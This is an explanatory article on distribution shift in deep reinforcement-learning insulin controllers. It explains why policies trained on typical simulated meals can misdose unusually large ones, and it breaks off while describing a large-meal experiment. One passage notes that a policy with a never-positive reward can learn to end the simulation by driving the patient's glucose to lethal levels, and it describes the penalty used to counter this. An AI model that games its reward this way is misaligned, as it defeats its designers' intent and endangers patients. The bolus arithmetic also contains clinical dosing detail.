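# Distribution shift in deep reinforcement-learning insulin controllers: why policies trained on typical meals can fail on unusually large ones

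## Automated insulin delivery, learned controllers and distribution shift

An automated insulin delivery system, or artificial pancreas, links a glucose sensor to an insulin pump through a control algorithm that adjusts the dose every few minutes. People with type 1 diabetes use these systems to keep their blood glucose in a safe range with less work. Most commercial products run algorithms from classical control engineering. Researchers have also trained neural networks to control the dose by deep reinforcement learning, a method in which a network tries out doses on simulated patients, receives a score for what happens to their glucose, and gradually shifts towards the doses that score well. In simulation, several of these networks have done better than the classical algorithms. But their training covers a limited range of meals, and when a patient eats a much larger one, the network may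 produce a dose that bears little relation to what the body needs. Too much insulin can cause coma or death, while too little leaves glucose high for some hours.

### Insulin, glucose and the size of a dose

Type 1 diabetes is an autoimmune disease that destroys the insulin-producing beta cells of the pancreas. Insulin moves glucose from the blood into tissue, so people who no longer make it must take it for life. The American Diabetes Association (ADA) and the European Association for the Study of Diabetes (EASD) estimate in *The management of type 1 diabetes in adults* (2025) that about 9 million people worldwide have the disease.

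The sensor, a continuous glucose monitor, sits under the skin and typically gives a reading every five minutes. It measures glucose in the fluid between cells rather than in the blood, so its readings lag when blood glucose changes quickly. The insulin is also slow. Al-Dhaleai, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Pancreas and Closed-Loop Insulin Delivery*, give an onset of 10 to 15 minutes for the rapid-acting insulin in a pump, and a peak after one to two hours. If a controller waits for glucose to rise after a meal, the sensor lag delays its response, and the insulin then takes time to work.

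Insulin pumps deliver a low, steady basal flow that holds glucose level between meals and overnight, and larger single doses, called boluses, that cover a meal or bring down a high reading. The size of a bolus depends on two personal numbers. The carbohydrate ratio is the number of grams of carbohydrate that one unit of insulin covers, and the correction factor is the drop in glucose, in mg/dL, that one unit produces. *Robust Best-arm Identification in Linear Bandits* (2023), which uses insulin dosing as a test problem, calculates both from a person's total daily insulin. It divides 500 by the daily units to get the ratio and 1,800 by the daily units to get the correction factor. One of its simulated adults uses 50.4 units a day, so one unit covers 9.9 g of carbohydrate or lowers glucose by 35.7 mg/dL. If this adult eats 60 g of carbohydrate when their glucose is 200 mg/dL and their target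 is 140, the bolus is 6.0 units for the food plus 1.7 for the correction, or 7.7 in all. The formula increases the food dose in proportion to the carbohydrate even for very large meals, giving about 12 units for 120 g and 20 units for 200 g.

Part of each insulin dose stays active for hours. Insulin that has been delivered but has yet to act is called insulin on board, and a sound dose has to account for it. Suppose the same adult checks an hour after the meal, finds glucose at 220 mg/dL and applies the correction factor again. The formula gives another 2.2 units, although most of the first 7.7 units have yet to act. Clinicians call overlapping doses like this insulin stacking, and it can cause low blood glucose hours after the meal has been absorbed.

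The usual target range for glucose is 70 to 180 mg/dL. High glucose does most of its damage over years, while low glucose can quickly become an emergency. The ADA classes readings from 54 up to 70 mg/dL as level 1 hypoglycaemia and anything below 54 as level 2. *Critical Decision Thresholds for Urgent Physician Notification of Point-of-Care Testing Results* links the 54 mark to neuroglycopenic impairment, which occurs when the brain is short of glucose. A pump can stop delivering insulin but cannot remove what it has already delivered, so the person has to eat something sugary and wait, which they cannot do while asleep.

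Studies of insulin controllers therefore report at least two outcomes. Time in range is the share of time that glucose spends between 70 and 180 mg/dL. Time below range is the share spent below 70 mg/dL, or below 54 mg/dL for clinically serious lows. Neither is enough alone. If glucose was in range 75% of the time, the other 25% could have been above 180 or below 70, and the difference matters a great deal to the patient.

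### PID control and model predictive control

Proportional-integral-derivative (PID) control sets the insulin dose as a weighted sum of how far glucose is above the target, how much that error has built up over time, and how fast glucose is changing. Engineers tune the weights, and the method needs no model of the body, but it reacts only after glucose has moved. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Closed-Loop Blood Glucose Control*, Fox, Lee and colleagues (2020) tuned a PID controller separately for each simulated patient, and its insulin delivery still peaked roughly an hour after a meal. They also note that PID control without extra safeguards can deliver too much insulin and cause hypoglycaemia.

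Model predictive control (MPC) uses an explicit mathematical model of how glucose responds to insulin. At each new reading, the controller forecasts glucose, searches for the dose schedule with the lowest penalty within fixed safety limits, and delivers the first dose. *Hybrid Control Policy for Artificial Pancreas via Ensemble Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Lv, Wu and colleagues, 2023) describes a version in which the penalty rises when predicted glucose leaves a target zone, when it is climbing, and when the dose departs from the basal rate. The forecast depends on the model's accuracy, and fitting a model to one person is difficult. An unannounced meal also makes the forecast less accurate, because the model has no carbohydrate to account for the rise in glucose.

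Forecasting seems to help in practice. In a randomised crossover trial by Al-Dhaleai and colleagues, personalised model predictive control (MPC) kept participants' glucose in the target range 74.4% of the time, compared with 63.7% for proportional-integral-derivative (PID) control. Five hours after an unannounced 65 g meal, glucose was 181 mg/dL under MPC and 220 mg/dL under PID. Time below 70 mg/dL did not differ significantly.

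### Hybrid and fully closed-loop systems

A hybrid closed-loop system adjusts basal insulin automatically, and some versions add correction doses, but the user still announces meals. Royston, Hovorka and Boughton (2025), in *Closed-loop therapy*, describe these systems as the standard of care for type 1 diabetes. A fully closed-loop system works without meal announcements. Lal, Braune and colleagues (2026), in *Fully closed-loop systems*, point out that some people use the term for any such system, and others only for one that needs no user input. In January 2026, they found that no commercial system had regulatory clearance for use without meal announcements, so people who wanted this relied on open-source software.

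Fully automated insulin delivery is appealing because people misjudge the carbohydrate in their food or forget to enter it, as Ibrahim, Beneyto and colleagues (2026) observe in *On the road to fully automated insulin delivery*, a review of 69 studies. Manufacturers are also moving towards full automation. In *Diabetes Dialogue*, Bellini (2026) covers a feasibility trial of an algorithm with optional meal announcements in 24 adults, and Isaacs (2026) mentions neural-network systems in phase 3 trials. Isaacs also summarises a consensus roadmap from October 2026 that requires a fully closed-loop system to work without mandatory meal or activity announcements and keep time below 54 mg/dL under 1%.

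Announcements matter particularly for large meals. When a person announces a meal, the controller receives the number of grams of carbohydrate before or as they eat. Without an announcement, it has to detect the meal from rising glucose, which typically took 25 to 40 minutes for the algorithms in the review by Ibrahim and colleagues. Lal and colleagues explain that more carbohydrate causes a greater rise and requires more insulin, and that delivery then has to fall quickly once glucose stops rising. In their account of one trial, adults who stopped announcing meals for 12 weeks averaged 66% time in range, against 69% for those who continued, so the effect of not announcing everyday meals can be small.

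### Dosing as a learning problem

Reinforcement learning treats control as a series of decisions. At each step, the controller takes an action, the environment's state changes, and the controller receives a reward. A policy is a function that maps the controller's observations to actions. The goal of training is to find the policy with the largest expected total reward. In deep reinforcement learning, the policy is a neural network.

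No sensor measures how much food remains in the gut or how much insulin remains under the skin, so researchers treat insulin dosing as a partially observed Markov decision process, in which the policy must act on incomplete and noisy observations. Fox and colleagues simulate the body with 13 state variables but give the policy none of them. The policy instead receives the last four hours of glucose sensor readings and insulin doses at five-minute intervals, 48 of each, with nothing to mark the start of a meal. Lv and colleagues give their policy more information: the glucose level, carbohydrate intake, meal bolus and insulin on board.

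The action is the amount of insulin to deliver over the next five minutes. Fox and colleagues cap it at roughly a normal meal bolus for the patient, and they map half of the network's output range to no insulin. When they removed this mapping for one simulated child, the rate of catastrophic failures, meaning runs in which glucose fell below 5 mg/dL, rose from zero to 6.6%.

The reward has to express the difference in danger between high and low glucose. Fox and colleagues use the negative of the Magni risk function. With the constants in *Flexible Blood Glucose Control* (2025), the risk at a glucose level g, in mg/dL, is

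risk(g) = 10 × [3.5506 × ((ln g)^0.8353 − 3.7932)]²

This risk is zero near 139 mg/dL and equals 25 at both 70 and 280, so a fall of about 70 from that level adds as much risk as a rise of about 140. The imbalance grows at lower glucose levels. At 54 mg/dL the risk is 48, which high glucose reaches only at about 368. (Fox and colleagues print the formula with a different first constant and different brackets, which gives a risk above 500 at 70 mg/dL and contradicts the value of 25 in their text.) *Interpretable Language Model for Closed-Loop Type 1 Diabetes Control* (2026) uses the closely related Kovatchev risk index and explains the logarithm by noting that the dangerous low range spans about 50 mg/dL and the high range several hundred, so lows would look minor on the raw scale.

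If the reward is never positive, the quickest way for a policy to stop losing points is to end the simulation, which happens when the patient's glucose reaches a lethal level. Fox and colleagues countered this with a penalty of 100,000 for any run that went below 10 or above 1,000 mg/dL. On a subset of six patients, the penalty cut catastrophic failures from 4.2% to 0.2%. They also used a discount factor of 0.99 per step, so a reward almost six hours away still counts half as much as an immediate one, which is long enough to cover most of a dose's effect.

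Researchers disagree about the best reward. Fox and colleagues compared the Magni function with rewards based on time in range and distance from a target, and found that the Magni function led to less hypoglycaemia. *End-to-end Offline Reinforcement Learning for Glycemia Control* (2023) found that the Magni reward was among those that tracked time in range and time below range least closely. In that study, however, a reward based only on whether glucose was in range gave so little information at high glucose that the policy sometimes failed to bring glucose down after meals.

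Soft actor-critic (SAC), the algorithm that both Fox and colleagues and Lv and colleagues use, trains two kinds of network. The actor is the policy. It takes recent readings and outputs a mean dose and a spread around it, and during training the program draws the actual dose at random from that distribution. The critic estimates how much reward will follow if the patient gets a certain dose in a certain situation. After each step, the program stores the situation, the dose, the reward and the next situation, and it later replays these records in batches. For each record, it moves the critic's estimate towards the reward received plus the critic's discounted estimate of what follows, and it moves the actor towards doses for which the critic estimates more reward. "Soft" refers to an entropy bonus for keeping the spread of doses wide, so that training continues to sample different doses and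 doesn't settle on one too early. After training, Fox and colleagues deliver the mean dose instead of a random draw.

### The simulator and its virtual patients

Because trial and error with insulin doses could hurt a real patient, most researchers in the field use the UVA/Padova simulator. Its equations, developed at the universities of Virginia and Padova, model how the liver produces glucose, the gut absorbs it and insulin lowers it. The US Food and Drug Administration accepts the simulator as a substitute for some animal tests. An open-source version comes with 30 virtual patients: ten children, ten adolescents and ten adults. Each patient is a fixed set of physiological parameters, and their insulin needs range from 16 to 60 units a day. A separate program randomizes the number, size and timing of meals.

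Fox and colleagues trained a policy for each of the 30 simulated patients and tested every method on 90,000 simulated days. Without meal announcements, the learned policies had a median risk of 6.50, compared with 8.86 for PID, and a median time below 70 mg/dL of 0.73%, compared with 1.98%. They delivered most of their post-meal insulin within an hour, while PID took more than 90 minutes. So the networks had learned to recognise a meal from the glucose curve and respond early, which a fully closed-loop system needs to do.

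There are two reasons to be cautious about these numbers. First, tests can easily miss rare failures. For a variant that adapts one patient's network to another patient, Fox and colleagues counted 20 catastrophic failures in 9,000 ten-day runs, but none in a subset that covered more than 12 years of simulated time. Second, the test meals were new random draws from the same generator as the training meals, so passing the test doesn't show how a policy handles meals that the generator hardly ever produces.

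### Three kinds of distribution shift

Distribution shift is a difference between the conditions in which a policy is trained and those in which it is used. A situation is out of distribution when it is so unlike the training data that good training results are weak evidence of how the policy will behave there. Lv and colleagues warn that a learned insulin policy may make unpredictable and potentially fatal decisions in unfamiliar states.

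Fox and colleagues formulate insulin control as a decision process whose environment has three parts: a meal schedule, which determines what the person eats and when; a body, which turns food and insulin into glucose; and an observation function, which turns the true state into a sensor reading. A change in any of them after training can cause a distribution shift.

If a faulty sensor reads 60 mg/dL too high, the controller receives 170 when the true glucose level is 110, and it may add insulin that the person does not need. The policy has responded properly to a false reading, and any other controller would be open to the same error. Lal and colleagues stress that automated systems depend entirely on continuous, accurate sensor data and a working pump.

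A different patient changes the dynamics, because the same dose can have a stronger or weaker effect than it had in training, even when the readings look ordinary. Kwon, Lamp and Feng (2026) studied this case in *Safety Generalization Under Distribution Shift in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, using eight algorithms that train a policy to respect a safety limit. Policies that kept within the limit on the training patients frequently broke it on new patients. The system they tested recommends boluses and meals and does not run a pump continuously, but the result probably applies to pump controllers too, since training can fit them to particular patients in the same way.

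Unusually large meals, differences in patients' bodies and faulty sensors are worth distinguishing because they need different remedies. A huge meal changes the input but not the patient's physiology, so a good model of that physiology is still useful. The model may be wrong, however, for a different body. A check for strange-looking readings won't catch a faulty sensor whose readings look normal. These distinctions are somewhat less clear with real meals. Al-Dhaleai and colleagues note that fat and protein can delay and prolong the rise in glucose, so a heavy restaurant dinner may be unfamiliar in timing as well as size.

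In the simplest version of the large-meal problem, though, the patient is the same as in training and the sensor works. Anyone who knew the grams of carbohydrate could estimate a reasonable dose with the carbohydrate ratio. But the policy receives only the glucose curve, which rises higher or for longer than the curves it trained on.

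## Why a very large meal is unfamiliar to the policy and how it can end in low glucose

A policy without meal announcements chooses doses from the shape of the glucose curve, and it learns to do this from the curves that occur in training. Dosing for a very large meal can fail at several points: training may include no such meal, the early rise in glucose may not reveal the meal's size, the networks may give a poor dose for readings outside the training range, and any excess insulin may keep acting after the meal has been absorbed. Published code and equations settle some of these points, but explanations of what happens inside the networks rest mostly on inference.

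### Meal sizes in training

Fox and colleagues published their meal generator in full, so it is possible to work out how often a large meal would turn up. The generator first estimates the calories a simulated patient burns at rest (the basal metabolic rate, or BMR) from weight in kilograms, height in centimetres and age in years:

BMR = 66.5 + 13.75 × weight + 5.003 × height − 6.755 × age

The program assumes that carbohydrate supplies 45% of the calories a person burns in a day, at 4 kcal per gram. A 30-year-old man who weighs 70 kg and is 175 cm tall burns about 1,702 kcal, which gives 191 g of carbohydrate a day. Breakfast, lunch and dinner each have a 95% probability of occurring, and each of three snacks has a 30% probability. His average dinner contains 81 g of carbohydrate, which is 35.2% of his daily total multiplied by 1.2. The program draws the actual size from a normal distribution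 whose standard deviation is 15% of the average, or 12 g for his dinner.

A dinner of 150 g is 5.7 standard deviations above his average, and the generator would produce one that large about once in 170 million dinners. Training from scratch lasts 300 rounds of 20 simulated days, or roughly 5,700 dinners, and the largest of them would probably be around 125 g. The policy therefore almost certainly trains without a 150 g dinner.

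Whether a meal counts as very large depends on the patient. A 100 g dinner is unremarkable for this man, since about one in 17 of his dinners is at least that big. For a nine-year-old who weighs 30 kg and is 135 cm tall, the same formula gives an average dinner of 52 g, and 100 g is more than six standard deviations above that average.

Two details make a very large meal slightly less unfamiliar than this calculation suggests. Fox and colleagues report that their code used the wrong age for many patients, which changed the estimated metabolic rate by up to 10%. If the man's average dinner were 10% larger, 150 g would still be 4.6 standard deviations above it. Breakfast can also come as late as 9:00 and lunch as early as 10:00, so on rare days the man eats about 125 g within an hour or so. This is probably the closest the policy's training comes to a very large meal.

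Narrow meal distributions are still in use. *Application of Deep Reinforcement Learning to Event-Triggered Control for Networked Artificial Pancreas* (2026) uses the same meal probabilities and gives everyone an average breakfast of 45 g and an average lunch of 70 g, both with a standard deviation of 10 g, so a 150 g lunch is eight standard deviations above the mean.

Real meals vary far more than the generator's. CiplaMed's *Conference Highlights* summarises an analysis of 301 meals with carbohydrate counts taken from food labels. They averaged 63.9 g, with a standard deviation of 34.8 g, or 54% of the average. A 150 g meal is only about 2.5 standard deviations above that average, so a person could easily eat one several times a year. The comparison is a little unfair, because the 301 meals mix different people and times of day, while the generator's 15% applies to one person's dinners.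 But pooling the man's breakfasts, lunches and dinners would raise his figure only to about 20%. Camerlingo, Vettoretti and colleagues argue more broadly in *Mathematical Models of Meal Amount and Timing Variability* that published simulators don't realistically describe some of the habits that affect glucose, so they built a more realistic model of meal size and timing.

### What a large meal does in the simulator and in the body

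The UVA/Padova simulator moves carbohydrate through three compartments: solid food in the stomach, ground-up food in the stomach, and the intestine. It leaves each compartment at a rate proportional to the amount there. For the grinding of solid food and for absorption from the intestine into the blood, the proportion is constant. For gastric emptying, the step from stomach to intestine, it changes as the meal goes down. Ritschel, Reenberg and colleagues (2023), in *Mathematical meal models for simulation of human metabolism*, give the emptying rate k as

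k = k_min + ½(k_max − k_min) × [tanh(α(Q − bD)) − tanh(β(Q − cD)) + 2]

α = 5 / (2D(1 − b)) and β = 5 / (2Dc)

Q is the carbohydrate still in the stomach, D is the size of the meal, and b and c are fractions between 0 and 1. The function tanh rises smoothly from −1 to 1. According to *Automatic computation of the glycemic index* (Credali, Venuti and colleagues, 2025), the stomach empties at the maximum rate when it holds the whole meal, slows to the minimum during the main part of digestion, and speeds up again when nearly empty. In one of the paper's illustrations, b is 0.9 and c is 0.2, so emptying slows when about 90% of the meal is left and speeds up when about 20% is left.

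Ritschel and colleagues prove that a large meal in this model empties on the same schedule as a small one, with all amounts scaled up in proportion to meal size. Substituting the formula for α into α(Q − bD) gives 2.5 × (Q/D − b) / (1 − b), and the term with β simplifies in the same way. The meal size D then appears only in Q/D, the fraction of the meal still in the stomach. With the values above, the slow phase runs from 54 g to 12 g left in the stomach for a 60 g meal, and from 135 g to 30 g for a 150 g meal, and both meals reach these points at the same minute. Glucose from the larger meal therefore enters the blood 2.5 times as fast throughout.

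The exception is when the simulated patient eats a fixed number of grams per minute, because a larger meal then takes longer to eat and the curve stretches. The open-source version of the simulator also had a bug in this part of the code, which manueich reported in *Units in the Meal Absoption Model*: a sum mixed grams with milligrams. The maintainer confirmed the error in May 2022, so earlier studies, including the one by Fox and colleagues, may have run with a distorted emptying rate.

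Once glucose is in the blood, the response is no longer proportional to the size of the meal. Muscle and fat take up glucose at the rate V × G / (K + G), where G is the glucose in the tissue, V is a maximum that rises with insulin, and K is a constant. At G = K, uptake is half the maximum. If G triples, uptake rises only to three quarters of the maximum, so the tissues clear a smaller share of a large load. The kidneys clear a larger share, because above a threshold they pass glucose into the urine in proportion to the excess. The liver produces less glucose as glucose and insulin rise, but its production can't fall below zero. Credali and colleagues apply these equations to healthy people, and *A comparison among three maximal mathematical models of the glucose-insulin system* lists the same uptake and kidney terms for the UVA/Padova model. Because of these terms, the peak after 150 g need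 not be 2.5 times as far above the starting level as the peak after 60 g.

Even so, a large meal in the simulator behaves much like a scaled-up typical meal. A controller that multiplied its usual insulin response by 2.5 would come close to the right total dose, and the bolus formula for announced meals scales the dose in this way. If a learned policy fails on such a meal in simulation, the main reason is more likely to be that the network's output doesn't scale with the meal than that the gut does something new.

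In real people, however, the gut limits how quickly a large meal is absorbed. *Influence of gastric emptying on the control of postprandial glycemia* describes a feedback from the intestine that slows the stomach and keeps energy absorption at roughly 2 to 3 kcal per minute. At that rate, the 240 kcal in 60 g of carbohydrate would take 80 to 120 minutes to absorb, and the 600 kcal in 150 g would take 200 to 300 minutes. *Postprandial Glucose Control in Type 1 Diabetes*, a review, reports that a larger meal with the same mix of nutrients empties significantly more slowly. Some other models include this effect. In one of the five that Ritschel and colleagues compare, larger meals hardly raise the peak rate of absorption but make absorption last longer.

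Clinical advice suggests that fast absorption can be a problem as well as long absorption. In workshop slides, ABCD (2026), a British association of diabetes specialists, warns that very high-carbohydrate meals digest faster than injected insulin can work and need a big dose all at once. A bowl of white rice and a pizza with the same carbohydrate could easily be absorbed at different speeds. For a policy trained only on the simulator's scaled curves, the rice would produce an absorption curve of unfamiliar height, and the pizza one of unfamiliar height and duration.

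Insulin's delayed action makes either case harder. A dose given half an hour into the meal has most of its effect well after glucose has begun to rise. The controller has to choose the dose while much of the food is still in the stomach.

### Inferring the meal from the first readings

The policy that Fox and colleagues trained responds to meals sooner than PID control, even though it has to infer them from the last four hours of glucose readings and insulin doses. In simulated patients, its insulin delivery peaks about 30 minutes after a meal, compared with about 60 minutes for PID. It delivers 54.7% of the day's insulin in the hour after meals, more than two methods that received meal announcements: a standard bolus calculation (48.5%) and PID with meal boluses (47.3%). These results leave little doubt that the network detects meals.

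The policy commits much of the dose early. Thirty minutes after a meal, it has received only about six new glucose readings. Delivering most of the insulin by then was reasonable in training, because main meals for the 70 kg man averaged between 57 and 81 g of carbohydrate and rarely strayed far from that. A dose for about 70 g was therefore seldom very wrong. If the meal is 150 g, the same dose leaves about 80 g uncovered.

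In the simulator, glucose from a 150 g meal enters the blood faster from the start, so a policy could in principle infer the meal's size from the slope of the early rise. But its training data contain no slopes that steep, so it has not learned what they indicate. In real life, the slope is a much less reliable guide to meal size. *Substantial Intra-Individual Variability in Post-Prandial Time to Peak* followed 30 children and adolescents with type 1 diabetes who ate the same standardised breakfast on six days. The within-child standard deviation of the time to peak glucose was 38.9 minutes after these breakfasts and 64.5 minutes after ordinary dinners at home. A steep rise could come from a large meal or from a normal meal that the child absorbed quickly, and these need very different doses.

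Another experiment by Fox and colleagues suggests that the learned policy relies on regular habits. They gave one simulated adult identical meals every day and varied only the spread of the mealtimes. As the standard deviation of the mealtimes fell from 10 hours to 0.1 hours, the policy's risk score fell by nearly 24%, compared with about 12% for PID. Part of the improvement came from fewer meals falling close together, which helped both controllers. The policy's larger improvement suggests that it also benefits from predictable meals in a way that PID does not. Its performance would probably suffer more than PID's when a meal breaks the pattern, but the experiment kept meal sizes constant and did not test this.

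*Flexible Blood Glucose Control* treats four hours as the longest time that insulin and carbohydrate remain active, and its controller receives four hours of history. If 150 g of carbohydrate takes up to five hours to absorb, the start of the meal and the first large doses drop out of the input while the rest is still being absorbed. Fox and colleagues found no benefit from a longer history in their simulator, but they note that it could matter in more realistic simulators and in real use.

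A policy that receives the size of the meal does not have to estimate it, provided that the number arrives in a usable form. In the test system of Kwon and colleagues, the policy receives the size of the next scheduled meal divided by a maximum, and the program caps the result at 1. A meal of twice the maximum would therefore produce the same input as a meal of the maximum size. Without the cap, the policy would receive the correct number, but that number would be outside the range it trained on.

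### What the networks learn about readings they never trained on

In soft actor-critic training, the critic and the actor learn only from stored records of past doses and their results. If no record covers the period after a 150 g meal, training does not correct either network's output for that situation. The critic may greatly overrate a 5-unit dose, and the error would remain because training never tries that dose after such a meal. After training, only the actor runs, and its doses after very large meals depend on what it learned from smaller ones.

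Good results on ordinary meals don't show that a policy will dose a very large meal correctly. Suppose one function gives a unit of insulin for every 9.92 g of carbohydrate at any meal size, while another gives the same dose up to 120 g and stays at 12.1 units for anything larger. The two are identical on training meals of 40 to 120 g, so no amount of training on those meals could favour the correct one, yet at 150 g they differ by 3 units. A third function could rise too steeply above 120 g and fit the training meals just as well.

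The network's design gives some idea of how the dose is likely to depend on glucose. Fox and colleagues use gated recurrent units, which read a sequence step by step and keep a running summary in numbers between −1 and 1. Because these numbers are bounded, the dose calculated from them is too, so at some point it must stop rising with glucose. The study caps each five-minute dose at roughly a normal meal bolus, which does little to prevent a run of large doses. Lv and colleagues set a tighter range, from zero to ten times the patient's basal rate, or at most 6 units an hour for a patient whose basal rate is 0.6 units an hour.

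The sensor also imposes a limit, because Fox and colleagues restrict its readings to between 40 and 400 mg/dL. The two ratios they use for insulin doses imply that each gram of uncovered carbohydrate raises glucose by 3.6 mg/dL, so 150 g without insulin would raise it by 540 mg/dL. The insulin the policy delivers keeps the real peak well below that. But if glucose passes 400 mg/dL, the readings stay at 400 and no longer show whether it is still rising.

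This explanation of how a trained insulin network behaves is an inference. Lv and colleagues measured more low glucose with a learned policy when they tested it on meals larger than any in its training. That result fits the explanation but doesn't rule out other causes. A direct test would feed a trained network the curves from steadily larger meals and plot its doses against the correct ones. These studies did not do this.

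Some training set-ups widen the gap by ending an episode when glucose gets too high. In *An Improved Strategy for Blood Glucose Control Using Multi-Step Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Wang and Gu (2024) trained a policy for one simulated adult and ended each episode when glucose fell below 70 or rose above 200 mg/dL. In their tests, almost all episodes ended with a sudden rise in glucose after food. The policy gave insulin around meals, but the doses stayed small even when the meal was large. Wang and Gu suggest that the range of doses may have been too small to prevent high glucose after a large meal. They also suggest that the policy had difficulty learning a suitable response because there were few large meals in training and each one ended the episode. They did not test these explanations separately.

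The limits vary widely between studies. Wang and Gu took theirs from *On the Challenges of using Reinforcement Learning in Precision Drug Dosing* (2023), which had lowered the upper limit from the 350 mg/dL used in the original open-source simulator. *The impact of temporal resampling on the safety of clinical reinforcement learning* (2026) uses an upper limit of 600 mg/dL and a penalty of 10,000 for crossing either limit. The last column of the table shows roughly how much uncovered carbohydrate would raise a patient's glucose from 130 mg/dL to the upper limit, at 3.6 mg/dL per gram.

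| Training set-up | Episode ends below (mg/dL) | Episode ends above (mg/dL) | Uncovered carbohydrate to reach the upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and Gu; *On the Challenges of using Reinforcement Learning in Precision Drug Dosing* | 70 | 200 | 19 g |
| Original open-source simulator | 70 | 350 | 61 g |
| Lv and colleagues | 39 | 400 | 75 g |
| *The impact of temporal resampling on the safety of clinical reinforcement learning* | 10 | 600 | 131 g |
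| Fox and colleagues; *Flexible Blood Glucose Control* | 10 | 1,000 | 242 g |

If an episode ends when glucose passes 200 mg/dL, even a normal meal can end it when the insulin comes late. The policy then gets no practice at bringing glucose down from a high level, including the stage when an overdose shows up, as glucose is falling and a lot of insulin is still active. With a limit of 1,000 mg/dL, as in the work of Fox and colleagues, a large meal would almost never end an episode, so the lack of large meals in training can explain more of the failure there than early termination can.

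The reward may also give little guidance at high glucose. Lv and colleagues give their policy a reward of 1 at each step when glucose is between 100 and 140 mg/dL and less outside this range. From 140 to 300 mg/dL, the printed formula is 1 − 0.473 × (g − 140)^0.918, where g is glucose, and from 300 to 400 mg/dL the reward is a constant 0.5. As printed, the formula gives about −49 at 300 mg/dL, where the reward then jumps to 0.5. The two pieces meet only if the coefficient is 0.00473, which gives 0.50 at 300 mg/dL. The formula for low glucose has the same problem, and its coefficient of 0.201 should be 0.00201. Both coefficients were probably printed as percentages.

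With this correction, a policy earns 0.5 per step at both 310 and 390 mg/dL, so the immediate reward doesn't favor the lower level. Getting below 300 sooner still increases future reward, and going over 400 brings a penalty of 10. But the critic has to learn this from what happens many steps later, and records of such high glucose are scarce. The Magni risk function, by contrast, rises from 30 at 300 mg/dL to 56 at 400.

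The flat stretch probably does little harm by itself. Lv and colleagues compared their reward with the Magni and Kovatchev risk functions over three meal scenarios, one of which had unusually large meals. Their reward led to the most time in range (83.5%) and the least time below 70 mg/dL (0.3%). The rewards also differ in other ways, so the comparison does not show what a slope between 300 and 400 mg/dL would have added.

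### From a wrong dose to low glucose

Large meals need large doses, and that alone makes errors more dangerous. The simulated adult needs a bolus of 6.0 units for 60 g of carbohydrate, 10.1 units for 100 g and 15.1 units for 150 g. Each unit lowers this adult's glucose by 35.7 mg/dL, so two units too many would lower it by about 71 mg/dL, from an intended 130 mg/dL to 59 mg/dL.

Suppose a policy always delivers 20% too much insulin. After a 60 g meal, the excess is 1.2 units, and glucose settles at 87 mg/dL instead of 130 but stays in range. After 100 g, glucose settles at about 58 mg/dL. After 150 g, the excess is 3 units and the calculation gives 22 mg/dL, a life-threatening level. So a policy could be just as accurate in percentage terms on large meals as on small ones and still cause far more hypoglycaemia after the large ones.

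This arithmetic treats the effect of insulin as constant, which is only roughly true at low glucose. According to *A statistical virtual patient population for the glucoregulatory system*, the 2008 version of the UVA/Padova simulator underestimated hypoglycaemia. The 2013 version changed the effect of insulin below a certain glucose level and added glucagon, a hormone that raises glucose when it gets low. Fox and colleagues cite a 2009 description of the simulator, so their simulated patients appear to lack these changes. Lows in such studies may therefore be milder than in the later version.

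A policy can give too much insulin for a meal that it at first underestimates, because insulin takes time to act. Suppose the same adult eats 150 g at 18:00 without announcing it, with glucose at 130 mg/dL. By 19:00, the policy has delivered 8 units, which is about right for an 80 g dinner but 7 units short for this one, and glucose keeps rising past 300 mg/dL. The policy keeps dosing every five minutes and delivers another 10 units by 20:30. Glucose has barely responded to the most recent doses, so the readings still look as though more insulin is needed, even though the total of 18 units is already 3 more than the meal requires.

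A well-trained policy should limit further insulin at this point, because its input includes the insulin it has already delivered. On ordinary meals, the policy of Fox and colleagues does this well enough to keep time in hypoglycaemia low. After a very large meal, however, both the glucose curve and the record of recent insulin are unusual. The network has to estimate how much insulin is still active from a run of doses larger than any in its training, and its estimate may be poor.

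The last doses in this example reach their peak effect between about 21:30 and 22:30 and remain active for some time afterward. If the stomach has emptied by then, as it would in the simulator, no more glucose is arriving to balance them. Glucose then falls too low late in the evening or during the night, three or more hours after dinner, when the person may be asleep.

A clinical trial shows a similar delay in people. *Impact of erroneous meal insulin bolus with dual-hormone artificial pancreas* compared correct and overestimated boluses for a meal with 45 g of carbohydrate. The typical dose was 4.8 units when correct and 8.4 units when overestimated. The system responded to the excess by reducing basal insulin, mostly two to three hours after the meal, and delivered most of its glucagon between one and a half and four hours after the meal. In accompanying simulations of meals with up to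 105 g of carbohydrate, overestimated boluses did not increase the time glucose spent below 4.0 mmol/L (72 mg/dL).

That result depends on a system that can deliver glucagon. A pump that delivers only insulin can do no more than stop delivering it. If basal insulin makes up about 30% of the daily total, this adult receives 0.63 units an hour, and stopping the pump for two hours withholds less than 1.3 units. That is under half of the 3-unit excess, and the effect is slow because the withheld insulin would mostly have acted an hour or two later. The simulated patients in the study by Fox and colleagues also never eat sugar to treat low glucose, so lows are harder to correct in the simulation than in normal life.

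The policy can also underdose, which is what Wang and Gu observed. If the policy in the example stopped after the first 8 units, the missing 7 would leave glucose about 250 mg/dL above its starting point, at roughly 380. That is unpleasant, and harmful if it happens often, but a person or a later dose can still correct it over the next few hours. Correction doses also act with a delay, so if several overlap, an underdose at the start of the meal can lead to an overdose by the end.

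## How much harm the large-meal tests measured

The most direct evidence on large meals comes from a simulation study that Lv and colleagues released in July 2023. They tested learned policies and a model predictive controller (MPC) on ordinary meals and then on meals larger than any in the policies' training. On the large meals, a policy with ample training on its patient caused slightly more low glucose than MPC, and a policy with only about six days of data from its patient caused far more. No one seems to have published a repeat of the test, so much of what is known about the size of the problem comes from ten simulated adults.

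### The experiment

The ten adults come from the UVA/Padova simulator. Each run covers 48 hours, with meals at 8:00, 13:00 and 19:00. On the familiar schedule, breakfast contains 45 g of carbohydrate, and lunch and dinner 60 g each. On the large-meal schedule, breakfast contains 85 g, and lunch and dinner 100 g each, which raises the daily total from 165 to 285 g. Lv and colleagues state that training included no meals of this size, but they do not give the range of sizes it did include. A third schedule keeps the familiar schedule's average meal sizes and times but varies them at random, with a standard deviation of 10% in size and an hour in timing.

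Every controller ran 20 times per patient on each schedule with announced meals and 20 times with unannounced ones, for a total of 200 runs per combination of controller, schedule and announcement setting. The first two schedules are fixed, so a patient's 20 runs on them probably differ in little more than sensor noise and carry less information than 20 independent runs would. When a meal is announced, a standard calculator works out a bolus for it, and the controller adjusts the rest of the insulin. An unannounced meal gets no bolus, so the controller has to supply all the insulin for it.

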